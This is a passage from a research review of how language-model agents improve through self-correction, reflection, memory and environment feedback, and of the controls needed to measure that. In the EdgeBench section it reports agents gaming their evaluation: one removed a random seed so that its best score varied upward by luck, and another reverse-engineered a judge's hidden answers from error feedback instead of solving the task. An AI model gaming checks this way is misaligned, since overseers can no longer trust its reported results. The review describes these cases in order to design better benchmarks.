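Models can also use feedback to improve their attempts without writing a reflection. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models the results of running their programs and had them explain the code line by line before fixing it. Accuracy improved most on TransCoder, where the model translates programs from C++ into Python. With test results and explanations, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 77.3% to 90.4%, and the accuracy of Codex, an older OpenAI programming model, rose from 80.4% to 92.5%.

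The feedback on TransCoder was unusually reliable. People had supplied ten tests for each problem, the model could see all of them, and the same tests decided the final score, so a program that passed was correct by definition. This setup is realistic for a programmer working to a fixed test suite, but most agents don't have a check that agrees perfectly with the final evaluation.

Chen and colleagues also varied how much information the feedback contained. When the researchers told Codex only that its program was wrong, it gained 8.9 of the 12.1 points it gained with full feedback. GPT-4 gained only 3.6 of its 13.1 points that way, and most of its improvement came after the researchers added the test results to the feedback. So the content of the feedback mattered much more for GPT-4 than for Codex, even though their final scores were similar.

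The MBPP results can be roughly compared with Reflexion's. Chen and colleagues gave the model one of the three human-written tests for each problem and kept the other two for scoring. GPT-4 improved from 72.8% to 80.6%, whereas in the Reflexion experiment it fell by three points on the same benchmark when it used up to six tests it had written itself. The prompts and starting scores differ, but one reliable test may well help more than several unreliable ones. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 revise its code without running any tests, it gained at most 3.6 points on MBPP and 1.1 on TransCoder.

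On Spider, where the model writes database queries, it had no tests to run. Instead, it saw the table that its query returned, explained the query and judged whether the query answered the question. Codex's accuracy rose from 81.3% to 84.1%, but GPT-4's rose only from 73.2% to 73.6%.

Many tasks have no tests, but an agent can still look things up. In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), a model checks its answer with a tool, writes a critique and revises. The tool is a search engine for factual questions, a Python interpreter for mathematics and an automatic toxicity scorer for offensive text. On three sets of factual questions, ChatGPT's average score for word overlap with the reference answers rose by 7.7 points. When the model had to produce its own evidence instead of searching, the gain was 2.3 points, and an older OpenAI model gained nothing.

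Those experiments did not use an answer key in the retry loop, but a web search can return the answer to a trivia question, which makes it very informative feedback. Gou and colleagues also report larger gains, marked with an asterisk, for a version that used the answer key to select only the wrong answers for revision.

The evidence for the interpreter is weaker. On school mathematics, ChatGPT improved from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter's output and to 77.0% without it, so most of the improvement didn't depend on running the program. An interpreter reports crashes and prints a result, but its output doesn't show whether that result is correct. In the toxicity experiment, the chance that ChatGPT would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries fell from 19.2% to 4.0%, but the same scorer provided the feedback and measured the outcome. The result shows that the model could lower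 this score, which may not be quite the same as writing less offensive text.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested an agent in Minecraft, a game with no fixed goal. GPT-4 proposes the agent's next task, such as making a stone shovel, and writes a program to carry it out. It then receives messages from the game, such as a list of missing materials, and error messages from the program. In one example, an error message shows that the game has no "acacia axe", and GPT-4 rewrites the program to make a wooden axe.

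A second copy of GPT-4 reads the agent's state, including its inventory, and decides whether the task is complete. If not, it suggests what to do. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task. When a program passes, the harness stores it in a library so the agent can retrieve it later. More complex programs can call simpler ones.

Voyager collected 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents. Nobody labelled its results, but the researchers wrote the code that produces messages about missing materials. One of those other agents, a version of Reflexion with access to error messages and Voyager's success checker, never made even a wooden tool in three runs. Feedback and reflection were not enough here, and much of Voyager's advantage probably came from choosing tasks of the right difficulty.

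The evidence for the library is stronger. Wang and colleagues moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four new tasks, three times each. It completed all of them. Without the library, it was slower on every task and failed to make a diamond pickaxe in one run. AutoGPT, a popular agent program, completed none of the four tasks on its own, but with Voyager's library it completed three of them at least once. Three runs per task are few, but another agent could evidently use the stored programs.

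### Carrying lessons from one task to another

Like Voyager's library, many later methods keep lessons for future tasks. The agent may see each task only once, so remembering where the lamp was helps only if another task uses the same room.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested a method for carrying lessons from one task to another on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of shopping, forum and code-hosting sites. After each task, the agent's own model judges from the record whether the attempt succeeded, then writes up to three general lessons, from failures as well as successes. When a new task arrives, the harness finds the most similar earlier task and puts its lessons in the prompt. The success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini-2.5-flash and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench's software problems,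 Gemini-2.5-flash rose from 34.2% to 38.8%.

The benchmark's answers were used to score the final results but didn't reach the agent, so these gains are free of human labels by the standard used here. On the shopping tasks, the model's verdicts agreed with the benchmark only 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues then simulated judges of different accuracy by flipping some of the correct verdicts. Success rates were similar with judges that were right 70% to 90% of the time, and highest with a perfect judge.

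This tolerance for error helps the method but makes the role of self-evaluation less clear. It is likely because many lessons describe how the website works, such as where to find the full order history, and remain true even if the verdict on the attempt was wrong. Results on the same shopping tasks partly support this explanation. Gemini-2.5-flash solved 39.0% of them without memory, 46.5% with lessons from apparent successes only, and 49.7% when it also had lessons from failures. About 70% of the improvement therefore came without lessons from failures. Retrieving four past experiences instead of one reduced success to 44.4%.

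The source of the signal mattered more in *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The agent in this study keeps a long list of short notes, called a playbook. One copy of the model attempts a task, another extracts lessons from the record of the attempt, and a third turns them into new or amended notes. Ordinary software merges the changes, because a memory can lose most of its contents when a model rewrites the whole thing. In one run of an earlier method, a single rewrite cut the memory from 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 122, and accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the model achieved with no memory.

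On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email, the playbook raised the average score of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4 to 57.2. The only feedback was the result of running the code. When the model was also given correct answers while it wrote the notes, the score rose to 59.4, so human labels added 2.2 points.

The result was different on FiNER, a task of assigning terms in financial documents to one of 139 categories. The agent has nothing to run, so it gets no independent sign of whether it chose the right category. When it built the playbook as it went without labels, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. With labels, accuracy rose to 76.7%. On a second financial benchmark, whose questions require calculation, the agent gained 11 points without labels. Zhang and colleagues conclude that misleading signals can degrade the playbook when reliable feedback is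 missing.

Some methods in this group use the benchmark's answers to decide which past attempts count as successes. *HyperSkill* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o judged its own attempts instead, success fell from 62.0% to 60.0% on one benchmark and from 44.2% to 38.9% on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. Results obtained with an answer key can therefore overstate what an agent would achieve alone. The agent had memory in all of these runs, so the figures don't show how much of the memory's benefit remained when GPT-4o judged itself.

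Access to the answer can also make a lesson worse. *Hippo* (2026) describes an agent that had to find code repositories with more than 100 stars (a measure of popularity) that a user had contributed to. The correct answer was that there were none. The model that wrote the lesson could see this answer, and it advised returning "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. The agent then retrieved this lesson for three related tasks and answered "N/A" in all eight attempts at each, although suitable repositories existed. A later version hid the answer and excluded lucky successes. Its lesson described how to sort the repositories and check their stars, and the agent succeeded in every attempt at the same three tasks. This version made both changes at once, so either might explain the improvement.

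Success can be judged more reliably than it was on the WebArena shopping tasks. In *DAEDALUS* (2026), agents invent practice tasks and a model judges the attempts. The model's verdicts agreed substantially with the official checkers of existing benchmarks, with a kappa above 0.7, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Task order also adds uncertainty. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites experiments in which the results of two memory methods varied widely when researchers repeated the runs or shuffled the tasks.

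The largest gain from a current model comes from robotics. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated two-armed robot using camera images and readings of the robot's position. The model practised each task in up to 15 training episodes. After each episode, it received the benchmark's verdict and score, reviewed its own commands and rewrote a text file of lessons on how to do the task, recover from mistakes and recognise when the task was finished. The researchers then froze the file and tested the model on 510 other scenes.

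Success rose from 46.7% to 81.7% overall, and from 11.3% to 82.5% on tasks requiring high precision. The agent without lessons had the same notes from a recorded demonstration, so the demonstration can't explain the difference. Some test scenes reused an object layout from training, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the scene. The feedback during practice came from a checker people had built for the benchmark, and a robot in a real kitchen would need another way to tell whether it had succeeded.

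Experience doesn't always help, even with recent models. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026), agents worked through seven tutorial mazes before a target maze. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's scores on the target. They raised the scores of the newer GPT-5.6-sol at one reasoning-effort setting and had small, mixed effects at a higher one.

### Reflection, signal or extra attempt?

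When an agent does better after a retry, the improvement may come from its reflection, from the verdict that triggered the retry, or simply from having another attempt. The experiments above only partly separate these causes.

In Reflexion's ALFWorld experiment, the comparison agent also got a fresh start after each detected failure but stopped improving after six or seven rounds, so extra attempts don't explain the 22-point difference. However, the reflecting agent also had more computation and, as the mug example shows, facts about the room. A plain list of object locations might have worked as well. On HotPotQA, Shinn and colleagues did test a simpler kind of memory, the record of the previous attempt, and adding reflection to it improved the score by 8 points. Both agents were told whether their answers matched the answer key, so this result supports reflection only for an agent that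 already knows it is wrong.

The comparison on HumanEval is less fair. The baseline wrote one program, while Reflexion could write several and use tests to help decide which to submit. Without a blind-retry comparison that used the same kind of tests, it is unclear how much of the rise from 80% to 91% came from learning.

Gou and colleagues came closer to this test by comparing revision after a critique with choosing the best of several new answers, using the answer key in both cases. Revision scored 4.5 points higher with one model and 3.3 points higher with the other. However, the critiques included text from web searches and the new answers did not, so the advantage may have come from the search results rather than the model's criticism.

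Testing a method on new tasks avoids the problem of extra attempts at the same task. With its lessons, Yao and colleagues' robot used about 2.3 million tokens per test scene instead of 3.8 million (calculated from the published figures). Extra computation during the test therefore can't explain its gain, though the practice episodes also used computation. It is unclear which part of the practice mattered, since a model could learn how a robot arm responds to commands without correctly judging a single attempt.

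Interrupting an agent and reminding it of its goal can also raise its score. Rodionov changed one instruction so that the agent would stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A simple program then resumed the conversation and restated the goal, but gave no advice or information about what had gone wrong. Average scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points across four combinations of model and effort setting. The agent also used more computation, and Rodionov says the experiments can't separate the effect of the extra computation from the effect of using the available information better.

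## Controls: the signal, the reflection or the extra attempts?

To separate the effects of the verdict, the reflection and the extra attempt, an experiment has to remove one and keep the others. When Shinn and colleagues ran such a test, the gain was only four problems. Later experiments removed the answer key, the critique or the memory of earlier attempts, or replaced revision with fresh attempts that used the same amount of compute.

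### Taking away the answer key

Huang and colleagues compared self-correction with and without an answer key on three benchmarks where earlier papers had reported gains: school mathematics, CommonSenseQA and HotpotQA. The model reviewed and revised each answer for up to two rounds. With the key, the loop ended once the answer matched it, whereas without the key the model always completed both rounds.

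| Model and task | First answer | Revised, answer key ends the loop | Revised twice, no answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

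Without the key, accuracy fell in all six comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 answered one fewer question out of 100 correctly.

On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. In one problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the task is to work out what he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. When then prompted to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake that wasn't there and changed the total to $37.50. That wording may encourage such errors, but the other wordings that Huang and colleagues tried on these problems didn't raise accuracy either.

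They also replaced the model's revisions with random guesses among the options it hadn't yet chosen, and still used the answer key to decide when to stop. On CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options, two rounds of guessing brought GPT-3.5 to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by revising. GPT-4 would have scored higher by guessing (91.0%) than it did by revising (85.5%).

### What ruling out one option is worth

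Suppose a model gets a share *p* of multiple-choice questions right, each question has *n* options, and the model learns which of its answers are wrong. If it then picks at random from the other options, its accuracy becomes

p + (1 − p)/(n − 1)

A model that guesses blindly among four options averages 25% accuracy. If it is told when an answer is wrong and guesses again among the remaining options, its accuracy rises to 50% after one round of feedback, 75% after two and 100% after three, although it knows no more about the subject.

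This arithmetic affects how to interpret *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024), which reported that every kind of reflection improved all nine models tested. Each model answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten exam and benchmark sets, then retried only those it had got wrong, so its score could not fall. In one version, the model learned only that its answer was wrong. In the others, it saw the correct answer and wrote a reflection, such as general advice or a step-by-step solution. Software deleted the answer options from the reflection before the model used it to try again.

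GPT-4 answered 786 questions correctly at first, which left 214 to retry.

| What GPT-4 had for its second try | Wrong answers fixed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the news that it was wrong | 41 | 82.7% |
| General advice | 54 | 84.0% |
| A random guess among three remaining options (calculated) | about 71 | 85.7% |
| An explanation of its error | 90 | 87.6% |
| A step-by-step solution | 139 | 92.5% |
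| All its reflections, with the answers left in | 185 | 97.1% |

If every question had four options, random guessing would have fixed more answers than GPT-4 did when it was told only that its answer was wrong or was given general advice. With five options, guessing would have fixed about 54 answers, the same number as GPT-4 fixed after general advice. GPT-4 may have done worse than guessing because the published retry prompt doesn't repeat the option it had chosen, so it could easily choose the same one again.

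Explanations and solutions beat guessing, but GPT-4 wrote them while it could see the correct answer. Even with the answer "Annapolis" deleted, a solution can still describe it as the capital of Maryland. Renze and Guven acknowledge this indirect leak. Their experiment shows that GPT-4 could follow guidance derived from an answer key, which is much easier than working out its mistake without one.

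### Do newer models still fail without feedback?

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that models could correct their own answers on general tasks through prompting alone. The exceptions were tasks with answers that are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.

Some of the apparent successes came from weak first prompts. In one earlier experiment, the model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly say that it had to use all of them, but the review prompt asked which were missing. When Huang and colleagues stated this requirement clearly in the first prompt, the model's first answers beat the revised answers from the original experiment. Revising these new answers made them worse.

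Results from newer tests disagree, partly because the tasks differ. Tao and colleagues compared revising an answer with answering from scratch, over ten repeated runs. On four-option mathematics questions, none of their five models did significantly better by revising, and Claude-3.5-Sonnet did slightly worse. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, got nearly all of these questions right at first. On questions about the timing of events, where it had more room to improve, its score fell from 53.6% to 52.0%. They report the same pattern for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

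Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found large gains from self-correction on a task chosen because its answers are easy to check. The model must set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the formula is true. It can check its answer by substituting the values into the formula. After one revision with no outside feedback, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. The models almost never changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

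The gains were much smaller on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, for a net gain of about one percentage point. That is roughly what a model would achieve by ignoring its first answer and answering again.

Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with extra attempts. The first answer took one call to the model, and revision added one or two more. On the logic task, a model might have done just as well by generating several new answers, checking each one and keeping any that worked. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of many correction methods, also reports gains both with and without outside information, though the gains were steadier with it.

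Reasoning models may also correct themselves before they finish their first answer, which leaves less for a second pass to fix. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors partway through models' reasoning and found that the models often recovered within the same response, even without special training in reasoning. A finished answer may be harder for a model to correct. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites work by Tsui (2025) in which models missed errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors came from outside. Adding the word "Wait" helped the models correct more of their own errors.

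The original finding still holds for questions that are hard to check, where asking a model to review a finished answer does little. But such a review can help a lot when checking is easy. These tests don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

### Does the critique matter, or only the check?

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether an agent whose answers get a sound check benefits from learning what went wrong or only from learning that something did. The tests used GPT-4 on 100 instances of each of four puzzles.

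In Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. In Blocksworld, it must plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same planning problem with the actions and objects renamed, so an instruction might read "succumb object a".

GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds. In one condition, it judged and criticised its own answers. In others, software checked the answers reliably, and GPT-4 received either just the verdict that an answer was wrong or also the first error, such as two connected points that were both red. In all these conditions, the prompt included every previous attempt. In the last condition, GPT-4 received the original prompt up to 15 times, with no record of earlier attempts, and the software accepted any correct answer.

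| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 judges itself | Sound check, "wrong" only | Sound check, first error named | Sound check, 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

When GPT-4 judged its own work, much of the damage came from rejecting correct answers. In a separate test of its verdicts, it rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings. The loop therefore discarded nearly every solution and continued until time ran out. On Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected only about 15% of correct plans, and its score improved.

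Extra attempts alone didn't help either. When Stechly and colleagues sampled 15 answers from GPT-4 and took the most common one without checking any, scores stayed within two points of the single-answer results. To improve, GPT-4 needed both the extra attempts and a way to recognise a correct one.

For three of the puzzles, naming the error made almost no difference, and fresh attempts did about as well as attempts with feedback. Fresh attempts also used fewer tokens because the prompt didn't grow with each round. With 25 fresh attempts, GPT-4 did better on these puzzles than with any kind of feedback. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a sound verifier.

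Their Blocksworld result is an important exception. Naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% that GPT-4 reached with 25 fresh attempts. The same kind of message did not raise the score in Mystery Blocksworld, which poses the same underlying problem with unfamiliar names. GPT-4 could apparently use a specific error message only when the words had their ordinary meanings.

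### Repair and fresh attempts at equal cost

Revising takes longer prompts and extra calls to the model, so a fair comparison has to give the alternative the same amount of computation. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) did this for programming. A model wrote several programs, and software ran them against the problem's tests. If none passed, the model received the error messages, explained what was wrong with each program and rewrote it. The method succeeded if any program passed all the tests.

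To compare repair with extra attempts, the researchers counted each repaired program as another attempt. A model that writes 10 programs and repairs each one once has written up to 20, so they compared it with a model that writes 20 fresh programs. On APPS, a collection of problems from programming interviews and competitions, GPT-4 did slightly better with repair, with a success rate 1.05 times as high as without it. It did slightly worse when it instead wrote 2 programs and repaired each one 10 times, with a success rate 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs.

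Starting with more programs probably helped because it raised the chance that one was nearly right. At small budgets, repair gave little or no advantage. Measuring the budget in programs slightly favours repair because it leaves out the explanations the models write, but Olausson and colleagues found the same overall trends when they counted all the text the models produced.

One experiment tested whether poor explanations of the errors were limiting GPT-4's ability to repair its own programs. Sixteen people with programming experience wrote explanations for 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, two per program. GPT-4 then rewrote the program 25 times from each explanation, both the human ones and its own. The rewritten programs passed 52.6% of the time with the human explanations and 33.3% with GPT-4's. The people rarely wrote any code, so GPT-4 wasn't simply copying their solutions. Of GPT-4's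 80 explanations, 32 were clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones.

When a weaker model received explanations from a stronger one, its repairs also beat both fresh attempts and its repairs without them. A good diagnosis can therefore help more than another attempt, but 2023 models often failed to produce one. The human explanations are a form of human label, so the results with them show how much room GPT-4 had to improve, not what it could do alone.

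In *Are Retrials All You Need?*, Potamitis and Arora (2025) compared methods at equal dollar cost, using GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. Each method could retry failed problems until the money ran out. Ordinary step-by-step prompting solved more problems than Reflexion on Game of 24, HumanEval and HotpotQA. It also beat Tree of Thoughts, which explores and scores several lines of reasoning.

The result depends on the budget. Potamitis and Arora expect Reflexion to overtake simple retries on HumanEval with a larger one. The result also depends on a reliable signal for when to stop, which on HotpotQA again came from the answer key.

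The most recent comparison is more favourable to reflection. In *DecompGym* (2026), agents write programs that solve large optimisation problems by splitting them into smaller ones. A judge can reject a program for using the wrong method or for producing a solution that isn't good enough. Agents that reflected on the judge's feedback succeeded in 117 of 176 retries (66%), while agents that generated a new program succeeded in 110 of 281 (39%). With reflection, agents solved as many problems in three attempts as they did in ten without it.

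Reflection helped much more when the feedback explained what was wrong. After the judge rejected a program's method and gave its reasons, the next program passed the method check in 42 of 44 cases with reflection, compared with 40 of 101 without it. In most of the failures that remained with reflection, the only feedback was that the solution missed the target. GPT-6 Luna, whose failures were mostly of this kind, solved 75 of 81 problems within three attempts with reflection and 76 without it.

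These results suggest that newer models can make good use of feedback about a specific error, as GPT-4 did on Blocksworld. However, agents that reflected also received their previous program, unlike those that started afresh, so their advantage may come partly from having something to edit. The two success rates also cover different sets of failures, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of the effect of reflection.

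### Controls a convincing study needs

Kamoi and colleagues' checklist for self-correction research requires researchers to state their question, keep correct answers out of the correction process, and write strong initial prompts. If they claim that revision beats other methods, they must also compare the methods using similar amounts of compute. The list below adds controls suggested by the other experiments, none of which meets every condition.

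1. The answer key is used only for the final score. It doesn't decide when the agent stops, which attempts it retries or what its reflections contain.
2. The loop runs on correct answers as well as wrong ones, and the results report how many answers it fixed and how many it spoiled.
3. The first attempt has the same task instructions as the revision, and the same tools wherever they could help.
4. A blind-retry group uses the same check and gets fresh attempts at the same tasks, without any record of earlier failures.
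5. Another group sees its previous attempt and learns only that it was wrong. Comparing this group with one that gets detailed feedback shows what the details add, and comparing it with blind retries shows what the agent gains from seeing its failed attempt.
6. A further group gets the same detailed feedback but doesn't write a reflection. Without this group, a useful error message can look like a useful reflection.
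7. All methods have the same budget in tokens or money, including the cost of critiques and longer prompts. The alternatives include majority voting and, if a check is available, choosing any answer that passes it.
8. On multiple-choice questions, the results include the score from ruling out rejected options and guessing among the rest.
9. The researchers measure how often the check passes wrong work and rejects correct work. If the check is incomplete, they score the final answers with separate tests.
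10. There are enough tasks and repeated runs that a handful of lucky answers can't produce the reported gain.

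## Benchmarks that measure improvement over hours and repeated attempts

Most of the retry experiments gave agents a few extra tries at short tasks. Agents now often work on one task for hours and can test and change their work hundreds of times. Researchers have built benchmarks to measure whether agents get better as they go.

A final score doesn't show how much an agent improved. An agent that finishes with 60 points may have started at 55 or at 20, and it may already have known how to do the task from its training. Benchmarks of learning therefore record a series of scores and report how the score rises with time, how late attempts compare with early ones, or how much an agent gains from feedback on its first submission.

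### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, July 2026) contains 134 long tasks. They include rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language, proving theorems in a form that software can check, and running a transport company in a simulation game. Human experts spent an average of 57.2 hours on each task. The researchers ran each of five models on every task three times, for 12 hours each time.

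The agent has two sources of feedback. It can run tests and simulations in its own workspace without limit, and it can submit its work to a judge, a separate system with hidden test cases or marking criteria. The judge returns a score, a verdict or a diagnosis. Between submissions, the judge scores the work at fixed intervals so that the researchers can follow the agent's progress, but the agent doesn't see these results.

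Individual tasks produced uneven curves, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's scores closely followed one formula:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here *t* is the time worked and S(t) is the best score so far. S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, and t_mid is the time to reach half of that ceiling. The exponent β sets how sharply progress is concentrated around t_mid.

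Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ceiling is 60 points, t_mid is one hour and β is 1. The agent scores 30 points after one hour, 45 after three, 50 after five and 55 after eleven, so each further gain takes longer. If β were 2, it would score 12 points instead of 20 after half an hour, but 54 instead of 45 after three hours.

The real curves flattened similarly. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models, averaged 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the weakest, rose from 23.3 after two hours to 31.0. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted each model's later scores with a typical error of less than one point.

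To explain the shape, the researchers model a task as a network of small units of score, where solving one makes related ones easier to solve. The rate of progress is then proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share of the attainable score already reached. Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and at the end because little is left to solve. The theory also assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the search required, so it uses the logarithm of time.

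The good fit is only weak evidence for this theory. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39. A special case of one of them, the Weibull curve, describes an agent that makes independent attempts at a pass-or-fail task and learns nothing from them.

A rising curve isn't evidence of learning either. S(t) is the best score so far, so it can never fall, and even an agent that submitted random variations could raise it by luck. While building the benchmark, the researchers saw an agent exploit this in the dungeon game NetHack by removing a fixed random seed from its program so that its results would vary more. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484.

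### One long run against six fresh starts

To separate learning from luck, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks under two conditions. In one, it worked continuously and kept its files and feedback history. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, starting each from scratch, and only the best result was kept. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, while the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1.

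This is the blind-retry control that many earlier experiments lacked, and it shows that extra attempts can't be the whole explanation. However, the continuous agent kept its unfinished work as well as what it had learned. An agent that has to write thousands of lines of code will get further in twelve hours than in two, even if it learns nothing from its mistakes. To isolate the effect of learning, an experiment would have to let the agent keep its files but erase the feedback it had received.

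A smaller test on 14 tasks suggests that the files and notes matter a great deal. The harness repeatedly started a new session in the same workspace, with the judge's feedback saved in a progress file. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 points with these restarts and 42.6 in one continuing session, so losing the earlier conversation apparently did little harm.

In one run, GPT-5.5 used feedback from the judge to improve its reproduction of the analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. The judge scored five parts of the result, and the agent's best overall score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. In the fifth hour, the agent concentrated on the most heavily weighted part, the speed and separation of the two black holes, and raised its score on that part from 64.2 to 89.0 in 17 submissions.

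Of the agent's 224 submissions, 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. If all 224 had been independent attempts of equal quality, only about six would have set a new record (the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/224), so the agent was clearly building on its earlier work. But some of that progress could have come from making small changes and keeping those that helped, which requires a reliable score but little understanding of the error.

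*EdgeBench* also reports that agents are learning faster. It measures how much each model gained in two hours on 18 tasks, chosen so that different models had similar first scores, averaging about 7 points. The gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. In a trend fitted to the leading models, the gain doubles roughly every three months.

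Similar first scores make the comparison fairer, but a model that programs better may still improve its score more in two hours, even if it uses feedback no better. The researchers also found that later models improved on their best score with a larger share of their submissions, so the gain didn't come simply from submitting more often. It could still reflect better programming as well as better learning, and 18 selected tasks are limited evidence of a general trend.

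Nobody graded the agents' work during these runs, but people had built the judges, and some judges contained the correct answers. Detailed feedback from such a judge can gradually reveal those answers. During development, one task involved fluid flow around a cylinder, and the judge reported the size of the error for each hidden case. Instead of modelling the flow, one agent treated those numbers as equations, worked out the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions and put them in a table. It scored a perfect 1.000, while the best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165. The researchers revised or removed the tasks on which they found such problems.

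### New games with hidden rules

Even a well-controlled gain on a familiar kind of task may come from knowledge the model already had. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Learn2Play Bench* by writing 20 text games whose rules an agent could not know in advance. In one office game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. The agent chooses actions, reads what happens and receives a score at the end of each episode. It plays 15 of the games for five episodes each and the other five, which are harder, for ten. Each group counts for half of the overall result.

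Scores are scaled so that 100 is the best known or estimated result for the game. The *learning gain* is the average score in the last few episodes minus the average in the first few. Five-episode runs use two episodes at each end, and ten-episode runs use three. For example, an agent that scores 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 has a learning gain of 55 − 25 = 30 points. Unlike a best-so-far score, the learning gain can be negative.

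Eleven models played in OpenCode, an open-source harness that lets an agent write files and run programs:

| Model | Average of best scores | Average score | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | +19.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 |
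| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | +10.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | +15.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | +14.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

All of them improved with practice. To find out what the improvement depended on, Li and colleagues also ran some models in simpler harnesses that differed in what the agent kept between episodes. The no-memory harness kept nothing, the raw-history harness put the full record of earlier episodes in the prompt, and Reflexion put in the agent's written lessons instead.

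| What the agent kept | Kimi K3: average score | Kimi K3: learning gain | Claude Opus 5: average score | Claude Opus 5: learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Raw histories | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Reflexion's lessons | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |

This is among the clearest evidence that agents learn from environment feedback. The agents without memory played just as many episodes and didn't improve, so extra attempts can't explain the other agents' gains. No one told the agents which actions were right. The games' designers wrote the rules and scoring, but the feedback was what happened in the game.

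The results are weaker evidence about which form of memory is best. Li and colleagues argue that raw histories can work better than summaries because the agent can return to the evidence when a conclusion is wrong. Raw histories did give Kimi K3 a clearly higher average score, but with Opus 5 they did about as well as Reflexion. Opus 5's score without memory fell by 5.1 points although it had nothing to forget, so chance or harder later episodes can evidently change the learning gain by several points. Differences of one or two points between methods therefore mean little.

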